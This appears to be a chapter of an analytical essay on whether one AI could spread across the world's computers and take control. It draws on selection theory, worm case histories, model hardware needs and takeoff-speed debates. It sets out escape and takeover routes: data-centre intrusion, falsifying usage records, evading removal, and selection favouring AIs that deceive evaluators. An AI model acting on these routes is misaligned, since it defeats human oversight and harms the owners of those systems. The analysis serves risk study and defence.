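The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree, even though a covariance of zero looks like a sharp boundary. In a clear case of Darwinian evolution, the members of a population vary a lot, copying is accurate but imperfect, and most changes are small. Success depends on a member's own traits rather than on luck. Boudry and Friederich apply this scheme to AI in *The Selfish Machine*.

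Two of the marginal cases on their list resemble a spreading AI. Empires grow at different rates because they differ from one another, but they have no clear moment of reproduction. Computer viruses multiply at different rates, but most never mutate. An AI that spread from machine to machine as identical copies would be marginal for both reasons, even while it still had rivals.

Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is how far an intelligent agent directs the process. Aircraft designers understand some of the physics, so they can avoid many of the failures that blind trial and error would produce. A self-improving AI would likewise choose its own changes with foresight. Boudry and Friederich see no reason why this should be any blinder than selection by human breeders.

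Boudry and Friederich add that blind selection was weakening long before AI. People and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the total weight of mammals on Earth, and people control how the livestock breed. In many countries, families have fewer children and far fewer of those children die, which reduces the effect of selection. They tentatively extend this trend to machines. They ask why an AI far more intelligent than people would submit to blind selection when it could design its own successors, and suggest that such an AI might even end the cycle of excess births and early deaths among wild animals.

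On this view, a lone AI would continue a centuries-old trend towards more foresight and would hardly be a sudden break, but this overlooks the number of planners. Breeders, companies and governments plan ahead, but there are many of them, and Boudry and Friederich accept that competition among planners can produce results that none of them intended. More foresight doesn't remove this kind of selection. A thousand brilliant AIs could each design their successors carefully and still find that the most expansive designs had spread furthest. Only a binding agreement among them, or a single planner, would prevent this.

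### The takeover as a selective sweep

The final contest itself could still be an ordinary evolutionary event. In a selective sweep, one variant replaces all the others in a population, and the three AIs in the example go through one in about ten rounds. Harris proves a more general result. If one group of programs eventually outgrows *b*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* rounds, while all the others together stay below *a*<sup>*t*</sup>, with *b* larger than *a*, the others' share of the population is at most

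$$\frac{1}{1+(b/a)^t}$$

With *b* = 3 and *a* = 2, this is less than 2 per cent after ten rounds. The theorem's growth rates are long-run rates, so a program may multiply quickly for a while and still die out because it designs poor successors.

Sweeps in nature are usually slower and far less certain. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) writes that a new gene with a 3 per cent advantage has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the population, and needs 768 generations to do so. But a sweep by AI would still be a sweep, even if it were faster. If several AIs differ, copy themselves with those differences and end up with unequal shares of the world's computers, the covariance is positive until the last rival disappears. If the takeover happens this way, the claim that the change is not evolutionary can't apply to the takeover itself.

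It is unclear how much that kind of selection explains. Yudkowsky points out that incompetent companies go bankrupt, so the surviving ones are more competent than average. But companies pass on little of their character to their offshoots, and a few rounds of failure could never have built anything as intricate as an eye. A commenter on his essay replied that even a single round of selection can have drastic effects. For example, if tiny self-copying robots had a circuit that stopped them from multiplying, and one produced offspring without it, the defective robots could overrun everything even though selection had built nothing new.

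Both points fit Godfrey-Smith's distinction between explaining where a trait came from and explaining how common it is. A sweep would explain why the world's machines run one AI and not another, but not how that AI became good at breaking into computers or writing software. Those abilities would come mostly from training and design.

Luck also matters more when there are few contestants. *Natural Selection beyond Life?* notes that a covariance can be positive by chance. If the most expansive of three AIs won because its developer happened to own the largest data centres, its expansiveness would correlate with success without having caused it. This would look like selection in the equation, but it would be a poor example of selection on Godfrey-Smith's scale.

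Where selection does pick the winner, the traits it favoured may persist afterwards. Harris considers a case in which people give more computing power to AIs that seem useful, and an AI can seem useful either by being capable or by deceiving its evaluators. If the two advantages add up and evolve independently, then under the locking condition and a limit on fitness, selection pushes both to their highest possible levels. The model leaves out evaluators who learn from experience, so it probably overstates the danger. It does show how a long contest could leave a skilled deceiver in control of the world. Selection would then stop, and the trait would remain unless the AI removed it.

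### Selection inside the winner

The covariance in the Price equation is zero for a lone AI only if the whole system counts as one unit. The equation applies equally to cells, organisms or groups, so whoever uses it has to choose the unit. Gardner shows how to split selection into a part between groups and a part within them, and the same method applies to an AI and its copies.

Suppose that the victorious AI runs equal numbers of two kinds of copy. One devotes 0.7 of its effort to expansion and leaves two copies in each round, while the other devotes 0.9 and leaves four. Only one system exists, so all the selection is among its copies. The covariance between effort and number of copies left is 0.1, and average effort rises from 0.8 to about 0.83 in one round. An observer who looked only at the whole system would put all of that rise in the last term of the Price equation and wrongly conclude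 that the AI had altered itself. *The Price Equation Program* shows that the last term can itself consist of selection among individuals within a group.

So a covariance of zero at the top level doesn't prove that selection has ended. For selection to end, something must also keep the copies from passing on their differences. Yudkowsky describes a suggestion from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, to encrypt the building instructions of self-copying machines so that a single wrong digit would scramble the whole set. Copying errors would then produce broken machines rather than working ones with slight differences.

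Some faults might still pass from machine to machine outside the instructions, but Yudkowsky expects them to matter little. He imagines a fault that lets a machine copy itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000. The faster type would need roughly 3,000 years of unlimited doubling to double its numbers relative to the other, but both would run out of material almost immediately. Copies of an AI, with their own memories and tasks, could come to differ much more than this.

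Remmelt (2025), in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control*, thinks no such arrangement covers enough. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) He argues that evolution would act through every interaction between the system's components and their surroundings as the components are maintained or reproduced, while a control system works only through digital processing. For example, server racks running the same software might still differ in ways that affect how long they last.

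No controller could track every physical interaction, but untracked differences accumulate into evolution only if they are passed on. If a factory makes every replacement rack from the same blueprint, a rack that lasts unusually long does not make later racks last longer. Yudkowsky's conditions for strong cumulative selection also include frequent new members and many repetitions of the whole process. Hardware is replaced every few years, so it might never meet these conditions. Selection is more likely to return among software copies, which start and stop all the time.

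### Selection without reproduction

Some theorists deny that natural selection needs reproduction. If they are right, an AI that lasts without reproducing might still be a product of selection, and Rainey's reason for excluding it would fail. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a simulation in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*. Instead of heredity, they require "memory", which means that the mix of types in a population stays fairly stable over time, whatever the cause.

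Their simulated world contains two types of unit, A and B, and neither can reproduce. The environment produces both, somewhat as minerals in a rock pore might produce different molecules. All the units die at regular intervals, but while they exist, As change their surroundings in a lasting way that makes the environment produce more As later. In the first runs, the environment initially produced Bs at twice the rate of As. When resources were unlimited and only As could change their surroundings, As made up 83 per cent of the population after two extinctions.

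In a later run, Papale and colleagues set up a grid of 100 small environments, only one of which produced As at the start. Bs lasted twice as long as As, and at each extinction a unit had a 1 per cent chance of moving to a neighbouring environment instead of dying. As dominated the grid after 20 extinctions and had almost entirely replaced the Bs after 35. When both types could change their surroundings, the outcome depended on the balance of their advantages, and in some runs neither type took over.

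An AI could spread in a similar way without copying itself. If businesses rebuilt their software around one system and universities trained engineers to work on it, people would keep installing it even after a failure shut down every running copy. More kinds of takeover would therefore count as evolutionary.

The theory of Papale and colleagues doesn't bring selection back once the takeover is complete. Like the standard theory, it relies on variation that affects fitness and a population large enough to keep chance from dominating. With only As in the grid, nothing would be left to select. An AI that lasts a thousand years has persisted, but selection for persistence needs other systems that lasted less well. Rainey's lone AI is therefore outside Darwinian evolution on either theory, and its lack of rivals is a firmer reason than its lack of offspring.

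### One lineage or one agent

Biological evolution has had one-off events too. All known eukaryotes, including animals, plants and fungi, descend from a single common ancestor, so the partnership behind the eukaryotic cell seems to have succeeded only once, though others may have formed and died out without a trace. The build-up of oxygen from cyanobacteria, which began roughly 2.4 billion years ago, was another. An AI takeover would have good precedents if "unlike past evolution" meant only that something happened once, or that one kind of organism transformed the world.

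However, neither event left just one survivor. Eukaryotes split into a huge variety of competing species, and bacteria and archaea survived alongside them. Organisms that could not tolerate oxygen survived in mud and deep water, while others evolved to use it. No single cell in the enormous population of cyanobacteria could have ended the release of oxygen, because even if some had stopped producing it, the others would have continued.

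One lineage has replaced all its rivals before. Every organism known today descends from a single ancestral population, which presumably lived among others that left no surviving descendants. Similarly, in Harris's theory, if each generation contains one program whose line has the best long-run growth, all programs in the distant future will descend from that program. But those descendants can be as different from one another as an oak and an owl, and can still compete hard with one another, so a lineage can replace all its rivals without acting as a single agent.

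Yudkowsky's essay describes a case closer to the end of evolution, in which "grey goo", a hypothetical swarm of tiny self-copying machines, consumes the Earth. If every machine were an exact and durable copy, less than one further generation might pass before the Sun died. No rival lineages would remain, and by his account nothing interesting would happen afterwards. The goo makes no decisions, so natural selection could end without any agent taking control.

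Unlike the goo, a singleton AI could choose to change its own goals, let a rival develop, or give its computers back. Farmers already have this kind of power on a small scale, since they decide which of their animals breed and can send a whole herd to slaughter. But their neighbours have herds too, and laws and markets limit what any farmer can do. It would be unprecedented for one agent to make such choices for a whole civilisation, with nobody outside to replace it if it chose badly.

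That depends on the expanding AI being an agent, and Boudry doubts that present systems are agents. He cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who describes AI products as loose collections of models, sometimes dozens, that start up for a single task and have no lasting, unified entity behind them. If something like that spread to every computer on Earth, it might be more like the goo than like a ruler.

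## Could one AI spread across the internet and keep the machines it reached?

An expanding AI needs computers whether it behaves like goo or like a ruler. Its files have to reach those computers, each machine or group of machines has to be powerful enough to run it, and its copies have to stay there after the owners find out. Computer worms have been spreading without permission for almost forty years, which has left a good record of how far and how fast software can do this. But those worms were tiny compared with a leading AI model, which takes up more than a terabyte.

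### What computer worms achieved

A worm is a program that runs by itself and copies itself to other machines. On the evening of 2 November 1988, a worm written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, began to spread through the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991) places it at Cornell at about 5 p.m., at MIT an hour later, at Stanford soon after nine and at Berkeley soon after ten. By morning it had reached universities across the United States. It guessed passwords and exploited flaws in two common programs, but it could infect only two families of computer.

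Many accounts say the worm infected 6,000 machines. According to Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, that figure began as a guess. Two of their colleagues at MIT told a television crew that perhaps a tenth of MIT's 2,000 computers had the worm, and reporters applied the same fraction to the whole internet. Nobody counted the vulnerable machines, so the share that the worm reached is unknown. The research institute SRI shut down more than 120 machines at one of its centres and found the worm on between a third and a half of them.

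Operators noticed the worm because its copies piled up until computers slowed down or crashed. Each copy was supposed to check whether another was already running on the same machine, but the check often failed, and one copy in seven skipped it. Less than 12 hours after the discovery, a group at Berkeley published interim steps to stop the worm, and patches for all the flaws it exploited followed that evening. Disconnecting machines also worked, but many sites shut down their email too, which kept the fixes from reaching others. One early warning, with correct instructions for blocking the worm, took more than a day to get through.

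Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003, was much faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found at least 75,000 infected machines and estimated that the worm had reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. For Code Red, a worm that infected more than 359,000 machines in 2001, the number had doubled about every 37 minutes.

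Both worms tried internet addresses at random. The spread of such a worm roughly follows the logistic equation

$$\frac{da}{dt} = K\,a\,(1-a)$$

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines that already have the worm, and *K* is the rate at which each copy finds new machines to infect at the start. While *a* is small, growth is almost exponential. As *a* approaches 1, most of the vulnerable machines that the copies find already have the worm. With 75,000 vulnerable machines and a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, the equation predicts that the worm would spread from one machine to half of them in about 2 minutes 20 seconds, and to 90 per cent in under three minutes. The real worm slowed towards the end because its own traffic clogged the network.

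Within an hour, many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic. Moore and colleagues point out that this did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. The blocking also disrupted unusually little, because few important services needed the channel Slammer used. If the worm had used the channel that carries web pages, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm did. Slammer spread no further because only a tiny fraction of the world's computers had the flaw it exploited. It was also easy to remove. It stayed in working memory, so a restart cleared it, and a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier kept it from returning.

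### Conficker and the problem of keeping machines

The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, is a better guide to whether software can keep the machines it reaches. It spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed about four weeks earlier. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. The study puts the number of infected computers a year after the worm appeared at five to thirteen million.

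The range is wide because researchers could count only internet addresses, and one machine can appear under many. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran's *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* recorded 4.7 million addresses for the first version and 6.7 million for the second by late January 2009, but in early February fewer than one million of the first and fewer than three million of the second were active. Nobody has a good figure for the share of vulnerable machines that Conficker infected. It spread over weeks and months, and because of a programming error it tried fewer than a quarter of all internet addresses.

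Once on a machine, Conficker disabled antivirus programs and Windows updates, and blocked websites where the owner might have found help. It also needed instructions from its author, so every day each infected machine generated the same list of 250 web domains and contacted them. The author had to register only one of these domains, while the Conficker Working Group, an alliance of companies and researchers, had to block all 250. When the group succeeded, the author released a version that generated 50,000 domains a day and could also pass updates directly between infected machines. The group had less than three weeks to arrange with more than 100 countries to block the new domains.

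The defenders mostly succeeded. Nearly a million machines received the new version, and criminals used some of them to sell fake antivirus software, but the author lost control of most of the rest. Cleaning the machines was much less successful, and Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found nearly a million still infected after six years, long after the author had given up. National programmes that helped owners clean their computers had no visible effect, and the infections seemed to disappear more slowly than people replaced their old Windows XP machines.

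Conficker therefore stayed on many computers that its author could no longer use. An AI whose copies could run and make decisions without outside orders would not have this weakness, although they would still need some way to coordinate.

Conficker did not have exclusive control of the machines it infected, either. Porras and colleagues had seen it displace almost all other malware on their decoy computers, which looked rather like a selective sweep. Years later, however, Asghari and colleagues found that some machines with Conficker also had GameoverZeus, a different criminal program. Similarly, an AI that quietly occupied a computer but left its security holes open would leave room for rivals, contrary to the claim that none would remain. Closing the holes would help little if the owner could install another AI.

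### What a leading model needs to run

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the weights of their strongest models, so the best evidence about the hardware such models need comes from open-weight models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the official description of a large Chinese model, lists 2.8 trillion weights. The model uses about 104 billion of them to process each token, which is a word or part of a word. The rest must still be in memory because the next token may require them. Bloomberg's *Kimi K3's huge size keeps demand strong for AI memory and processors* puts the model's size at roughly 1.4 terabytes even after compression, or about half a byte per weight.

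An ordinary laptop has perhaps 16 gigabytes of working memory, so holding Kimi K3's weights would take nearly 90 laptops, even with all their memory free. A data-centre chip such as AMD's MI355X has 288 gigabytes, so five or six could hold the weights. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and AMD describes a set-up that spreads the weights over eight linked chips. Such a server can handle many requests at once, but it is about the smallest machine that can comfortably run the full model.

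A laptop with a big enough disk could still run the model by storing the whole file and reading in only the active weights. At half a byte per weight, it would have to read about 52 gigabytes for every token. A fast disk that reads 5 gigabytes a second would take around ten seconds per token, or almost four hours for a 1,000-word answer. Keeping the most frequently used weights in memory would help, but the model would still be very slow.

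The AI could also give each of 90 laptops a slice of the model and pass the calculation from one to the next. If every step across the internet took 20 milliseconds, the delays alone would add 1.8 seconds per token. Reliability would be a worse problem. If each laptop were switched on and connected 95 per cent of the time, all 90 would be available together only 1 per cent of the time. Having three laptops for each slice would raise that to about 99 per cent, but each chain would then need 270 laptops.

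That is conceivable for a botnet, a collection of hijacked computers under common control. Five million laptops could form more than 18,000 such chains, and each could work on several texts at once. But the owners would soon notice that their computers had no memory left for anything else. The Rendon Group notes that the Conficker worm avoided detection partly by using few resources, which a model of this size can't do.

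Smaller models run on a laptop without any of this, but they are less capable. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer weights. If the memory needed for a given ability halved every year, a model as capable as Kimi K3 would fit on a 16-gigabyte laptop in six to seven years. Data centres would presumably be running much stronger models by then, so laptops might still be a poor base for an AI trying to outdo all others.

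Moving the weights can be slow too. Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, and Kimi K3 is about 3.5 billion times larger. Sending it over a 100-megabit home connection would take 31 hours. Over a 100-gigabit link, such as large data centres use, it would take about two minutes, though the operator could slow a theft considerably by limiting outbound traffic.

An AI could avoid most of the copying by spreading only a small program and directing it from a few data centres. This would give it access to millions of devices without running on them, which might help it steal passwords or hide its activity. However, the devices would add little to its processing power. Its control of them would also depend on their connections to the data centres, much as Conficker's author depended on the web domains that defenders blocked.

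### A few thousand guarded sites

The machines that matter most to the argument are therefore in data centres, which have the necessary chips, electricity and cooling. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and a few other companies own a large part of this hardware, and governments, AI developers and smaller cloud firms own much of the rest. "All available computing" may in practice mean a few thousand guarded sites rather than billions of phones and laptops.

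This makes the AI's task harder in some ways. Many of Conficker's victims hadn't installed an update, or had pirated copies of Windows that they rarely updated. Cloud companies employ security staff, keep records of what each server is supposed to be doing, and can disconnect a machine without relying on the software running on it. A server with eight of the newest chips uses more than ten kilowatts under full load, and somebody is usually paying to use it. An AI running there without permission would have to explain away the missing capacity or falsify the records.

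Concentration also has a drawback for defenders, because a cloud company manages enormous numbers of machines through the same control systems. An AI that broke into those systems could gain more useful hardware at once than a worm could collect from millions of homes. It might also be able to interfere with the tools staff would use to remove it. The number of separate control systems therefore matters more here than the number of sites, and it may be much smaller.

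An AI may not need to break into machines to spread. Companies rent out advanced chips by the hour, and an AI with money or a stolen account could rent them. People also choose to install AI. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that a successor of the same size became available for download in November 2026, under a licence that lets people modify and redistribute it, with some extra conditions for large businesses. An AI that spreads because it is useful can reach well-guarded machines that no worm could enter, but it stays there only while the owners are satisfied or unable to remove it.

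### What the self-copying tests leave open

Experiments have shown that AI systems can do much of the work of copying themselves. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported in 2025 that 11 of the 32 systems they tested had copied themselves without human help in a controlled setting, including some with models small enough to run on a personal computer. In RepliBench, a set of tests the UK's AI Security Institute published the same year, leading models completed many parts of the job but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. Models have become far more capable since then.

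Whether copies would go on spreading outside a test depends on how long they survive as well as on how fast they multiply. Suppose that each copy starts *b* new ones a day and survives for *T* days on average. The number of copies then grows if

$$bT > 1$$

A copy that starts one successor every two days and survives for ten days leaves five. If defenders remove each copy after one day, it leaves half a successor on average, and the AI gradually disappears. The value of *b* would also fall as the AI used up the easiest targets, just as Slammer ran out of machines to infect.

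A controlled test can show that *b* is above zero on machines the experimenters have prepared, but not how many computers on the open internet have both the right weakness and enough memory, or how soon their owners would notice. In such a test, nobody needs the machines back for other work, and usually nobody is hunting for the copies. *T* might be a few minutes in a well-run data centre and several years on a neglected server.

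Failure in a test proves little either. The experimenters may have allowed too little time or provided poor tools, and a model released a few months later may succeed. A more informative test would measure how long copies survive in a large network, closed off from the internet, while a skilled team tries to remove them. That test would still be imperfect, because the team would know that an attack was coming.

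### Malware that could not plan

Boudry draws on the history of malware to predict a long contest with escaped AIs. New viruses often gain a temporary advantage, and some rewrite their own code to escape detection. Yet defenders have adapted long before every computer was infected, and decades of malware have produced no true catastrophe. He adds that defenders would have obedient AIs to help hunt the escaped ones.

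He allows one exception, which is that an AI with a slight advantage in attack might improve itself so fast that it won permanently before anyone could respond. He finds this very implausible because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. He acknowledges that humans wiped out several species of large animals, but those animals were much less intelligent than humans, whereas an escaped AI would face other AIs.

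Slammer doesn't fit this history very well. Defenders failed to stop it before it had reached nearly all the machines it could infect, and it was lucky that so few had the flaw and that the worm carried no destructive instructions. Even so, it led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. Moore and colleagues thought the effects would probably have been far more severe if it had carried such instructions or attacked more widespread software. There has been no catastrophe partly because of what malware writers wanted. Criminals who rent out hijacked computers or sell fake antivirus software need the internet to keep working.

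The comparison with parasites has a similar weakness. A parasite that kills its host too quickly may not spread to another, so natural selection often favours restraint. An AI that locked the owners out of a data centre would lose nothing as long as the electricity stayed on. Selection among many escaped AIs might favour those that owners tolerated, but this would not protect against a single AI trying to take control.

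The most important objection to Boudry's inference is that malware could not plan. The worms repeated the same errors until their programmers fixed them, if they ever did. The Morris worm overloaded the computers it ran on, and errors in Slammer's code limited the addresses each copy could reach. Moore and colleagues describe a more sophisticated worm that could have stopped searching for new machines after ten minutes and lain dormant. Defenders might then have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. A capable AI could notice that a method was failing and try another, and could look for a different weakness in each type of system.

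Conficker is a partial answer to this objection, because a human planner directed it. Its author followed the defenders' work closely and changed the program in response, even adopting an encryption method barely two months after its publication. The defenders still prevented most of the damage they had feared. But they had weeks to respond to each new version, and had to negotiate with organisations all over the world. They could hardly have done that if a new version had arrived every hour. Human committees would be too slow against a planning AI, which is a good reason to automate the defence, as Moore and colleagues had already recommended after Slammer.

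Planning also helps defenders, whose AIs can search for unusual activity, test software before an attacker does, and write fixes. The history of malware suggests that neither side wins permanently when both adapt at similar speeds. It is much weaker evidence about the situation the single-AI argument describes, in which one side adapts much faster than the other.

### AI on both sides

In 2026, attackers and defenders both have capable AI. Metro Libre reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The model still solved 81 per cent of the problems in a difficult cybersecurity test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version without the restriction. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a company can use it to look for weaknesses in its own systems before a criminal with the same model finds them.

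A defender who finds a weakness must still get the repair onto every machine. Slammer and Conficker both spread through flaws that Microsoft had already patched. A published patch can even help attackers, who can compare the old program with the new one to find the flaw, and AI makes that comparison faster. AI can also help write and test patches faster, but it can't make a hospital restart its computers during an operation. Porras and colleagues mention a Conficker outbreak in a hospital's operating ward as an example of what may happen when an institution puts off automatic updates to keep its systems stable.

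In the longer run, defenders can hope for software without such flaws. The Morris worm, Slammer and Conficker all exploited a buffer overflow, a mistake that lets a program accept more input than it has room for, so the excess overwrites other parts of its memory. Programmers can rule out this mistake with a mathematical proof that a computer checks line by line. Such proofs used to take specialists years, but AI has greatly reduced the work involved. If they became normal for the software that controls data centres, attackers would lose one of their most productive methods, however clever their AI was.

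A proof covers only the property someone has written down and the parts of the system it describes. The Morris worm also guessed passwords, and Spafford mentions sites where it quickly found more than half of them. The second version of Conficker tried a list of more than 240 common passwords and also spread on USB sticks. Proving that a program handles its memory correctly would have stopped none of this, nor would it stop an employee from giving access to a persuasive caller. Old, unmaintained machines would also remain vulnerable.

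An AI that wanted nearly all the world's compute would have to get into nearly every important site and stay there, whereas an ordinary thief needs only one way in. Suppose that 200 operators each had a 5 per cent chance of keeping the AI out, independently of one another. The chance that all of them failed would be about 1 in 28,000. But real operators aren't independent, because they buy the same chips, run much of the same software and may rely on the same AI for their defence. One flaw could therefore open many sites together. An operator with different software, or with a data centre that it can disconnect from the internet, might do more to prevent a complete takeover than another hundred that all share the same protection.

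## Would one AI outrun all the others?

An AI's chance of getting past hundreds of separate operators depends largely on how much better it is than the AIs defending them. The single-AI argument assumes that one system would pull far ahead of the rest. Economists and AI researchers debated this assumption well before the first large language models, and they disagreed more about who else would share in an AI's gains than about how clever it could become.

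### How small differences could compound

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue briefly for a single winner in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Their subject is transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Unlike human ability, which is confined to individual brains, a program can be copied perfectly at almost no cost and run on whatever hardware is available. So even if several such AIs appeared together, Growiec and Prettner think small differences in intelligence would probably compound as each AI improved itself, until one dominated. They assume this at the start of their economic model and don't derive it.

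Suppose that two AIs have resources *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, which grow at constant rates *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>. The ratio between them is then

$$\frac{x_1(t)}{x_2(t)}=\frac{x_1(0)}{x_2(0)}\,e^{(r_1-r_2)t}$$

If two AIs start with one unit each, and one doubles every three months and the other every four, then after 24 months the faster one has doubled eight times, to 256 units, and the slower one six times, to 64. The faster one then has 80 per cent of the total, and after 60 months it has 97 per cent. By that point the slower one has grown more than 32,000-fold and nobody has attacked it, but its share is too small to matter much. A selective sweep in evolution works the same way.

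A head start alone wouldn't let one AI outrun the others. If two AIs both double in size every three months and one starts twice as large as the other, it has two-thirds of the total at the start and still has two-thirds ten years later. To increase its share, an AI would have to keep growing faster than its rivals. Cheap copying doesn't give any AI that advantage, because all of them could use it to quickly fill whatever hardware they got hold of.

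The speed also depends on what is growing. Growiec and Prettner put the historical growth of computing power at 20 to 30 per cent a year. If one AI's hardware grew by 30 per cent a year and another's by 20 per cent, the leader would need about 17 years to go from half of their combined hardware to 80 per cent. An AI that pulled far ahead of its rivals within months would have to do so through better software or by taking over existing machines.

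### Whether a lead feeds on itself

A lead could create its own difference in growth rates, since a better AI is presumably better at AI research. In a very simple model, ability *x* grows according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=k\,x^{p}$$

Here *k* is a constant, and *p* measures how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. Suppose *k* is the same for both AIs and one starts out twice as capable as the other. If *p* is 1, the leader stays twice as capable. If *p* is 2 and *k* is 0.1 per month, the leader is six times as capable after four months. A month later its ability becomes infinite in the equation, so in reality some physical limit must have taken over by then. If *p* is ½ and *k* is 1, the leader's advantage shrinks from 100 per cent to about 8 per cent in 20 months, although both AIs improve more than sixtyfold.

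With equally good methods, then, differences compound only if *p* is greater than 1. Nobody knows the value of *p*. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, discussed a paper that models whether AI's feedback into AI research could be strong enough to sustain itself. *p* may also change over time. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* suggests that progress might be exponential at first and logarithmic later. A leader that hit a bottleneck would then slow down while the others were still progressing exponentially, so they would catch up.

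### When the laggard can copy

The growth model so far treats the two AIs as if they were on different planets. In practice the laggard's developers can read the leader's papers, hire its staff, train on its outputs or steal its files. Suppose that this closes a fraction *c* of the gap each month, on top of the laggard's own growth. The ratio between the two no longer rises forever but settles at

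$$1+\frac{r_1-r_2}{c}$$

With doubling times of three and four months, *r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub> is about 0.058 per month. If copying closes a tenth of the gap each month, the leader's share levels off at 61 per cent within about two years. If copying closes only a hundredth of the gap each month, the leader ends up with 87 per cent. In this model, even a little copying prevents complete dominance, though a rival with 13 per cent might not be very secure.

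Copying with a fixed delay is less reassuring, because the same delay leaves the laggard further behind when progress is faster. If the leader doubles every three months and the laggard always has what the leader had six months ago, the leader is ahead by a factor of four. If progress speeds up until the leader doubles every month, the same six-month delay puts it ahead by a factor of 64.

### When resources run out

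In the example with doubling times of three and four months, the two AIs together hold 320 times as many computers after two years as each began with. If the world had no more suitable computers than that, and neither AI could take any from the other, growth would stop with the leader holding 80 per cent. To get the other 20 per cent, the leader would have to break into those machines or buy them from their owners.

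In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Growiec (2026) gives a reason to think that hardware would become the limit. In his framework, all production needs both hardware and software, and neither can fully replace the other. A simple formula with this property is 2*XS*/(*X* + *S*), where *X* is hardware and *S* is software. One unit of each gives an output of 1, and improving the software without adding hardware cannot raise output above 2. Growiec expects that once machines do all the work, software will be plentiful, hardware will be scarce, and economic growth will follow the growth of compute.

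This is in tension with the single paragraph on dominance that Growiec wrote with Prettner. If a shortage of chips soon limits the gains from better software, an AI can't leave the others behind just by improving its own code, and the companies that own data centres keep a lot of bargaining power. But the shortage would also make rivals' chips the most valuable thing the leader could acquire. Growiec also points out that technologies are information, so one user doesn't leave less for others. That helps a laggard as much as a leader, if the laggard can find out what the leader knows.

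### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent weeks arguing about these questions on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is their word for an AI's sudden leap in ability) records that they debated in person in June 2011, that a book of the exchange followed in 2013, and that Hanson wrote another post in 2014.

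The book by Hanson and Yudkowsky opens with Hanson's thought experiment about UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools are supposedly so good at improving one another that it will soon take over one industry after another. Hanson thought the nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s, partly to work better on the next tools. Engelbart was right about a great deal and other people built on his ideas, but his laboratory didn't take over the computer industry.

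Hanson reasoned from earlier jumps in economic growth, above all farming and industry. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the pattern he had in mind, in which many people improve many technologies and each invention gives others something to build on, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. The inventors of the steam engine couldn't keep the gains to themselves, because other people bought engines, copied them and hired the engineers. Hanson did expect AI to be fast by ordinary standards. He had modelled an economy run by software copies of human brains, and it doubled within months. But he doubted that one project could grow like that while the rest of the world stood still.

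Yudkowsky answered that with farming and industry, people improved their tools and grew richer, but their brains stayed the same because they could not redesign them. An AI could improve its own design, and each improvement would help it find the next, without any outside trade. He also doubted that AIs of different designs could exchange improvements easily, since an improvement that works in one design may be useless in another.

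Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about this because they had different views of what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into its design could make an enormous difference, and one team might have them first. Hanson thought intelligence was mostly a huge stock of separate skills and bits of knowledge. He argued that no project could gather all of that alone, so projects that shared with others would tend to beat those that didn't.

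The development of large language models fits Hanson's view on this point better. The models got much of their ability from vast amounts of human writing and compute, and all the leading developers use broadly similar methods. New methods have also spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and its weights about four months later.

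Yudkowsky was right that one system could become good at a very wide range of tasks. He has since said that AI became general much faster and earlier than he had argued it would in his debate with Hanson. But this happened at several companies at once, so it doesn't settle whether there would be a single winner. The loop he described, in which an AI does most of the work of designing its successor, is only now becoming observable.

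### From a lead to control

One AI project could be ahead of the others and still be unable to stop them. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* examines several of Bostrom's arguments for a single winner and finds that most leave a gap between being ahead and being able to stop everyone else. One argument is that a project made up of AIs would have no disloyal staff to leak its secrets. The dissertation accepts this but replies that competitors don't need leaks if they can make the same discovery from the same published science. Some competitors may also be working in secret, which would make them very hard for the leader to disable.

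A breakthrough also takes time to turn into power. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. Even then, the bomb didn't give the United States control of the world. According to the dissertation, rivals can use this kind of delay to look for a way to resist, which is usually quicker to find than a way to dominate.

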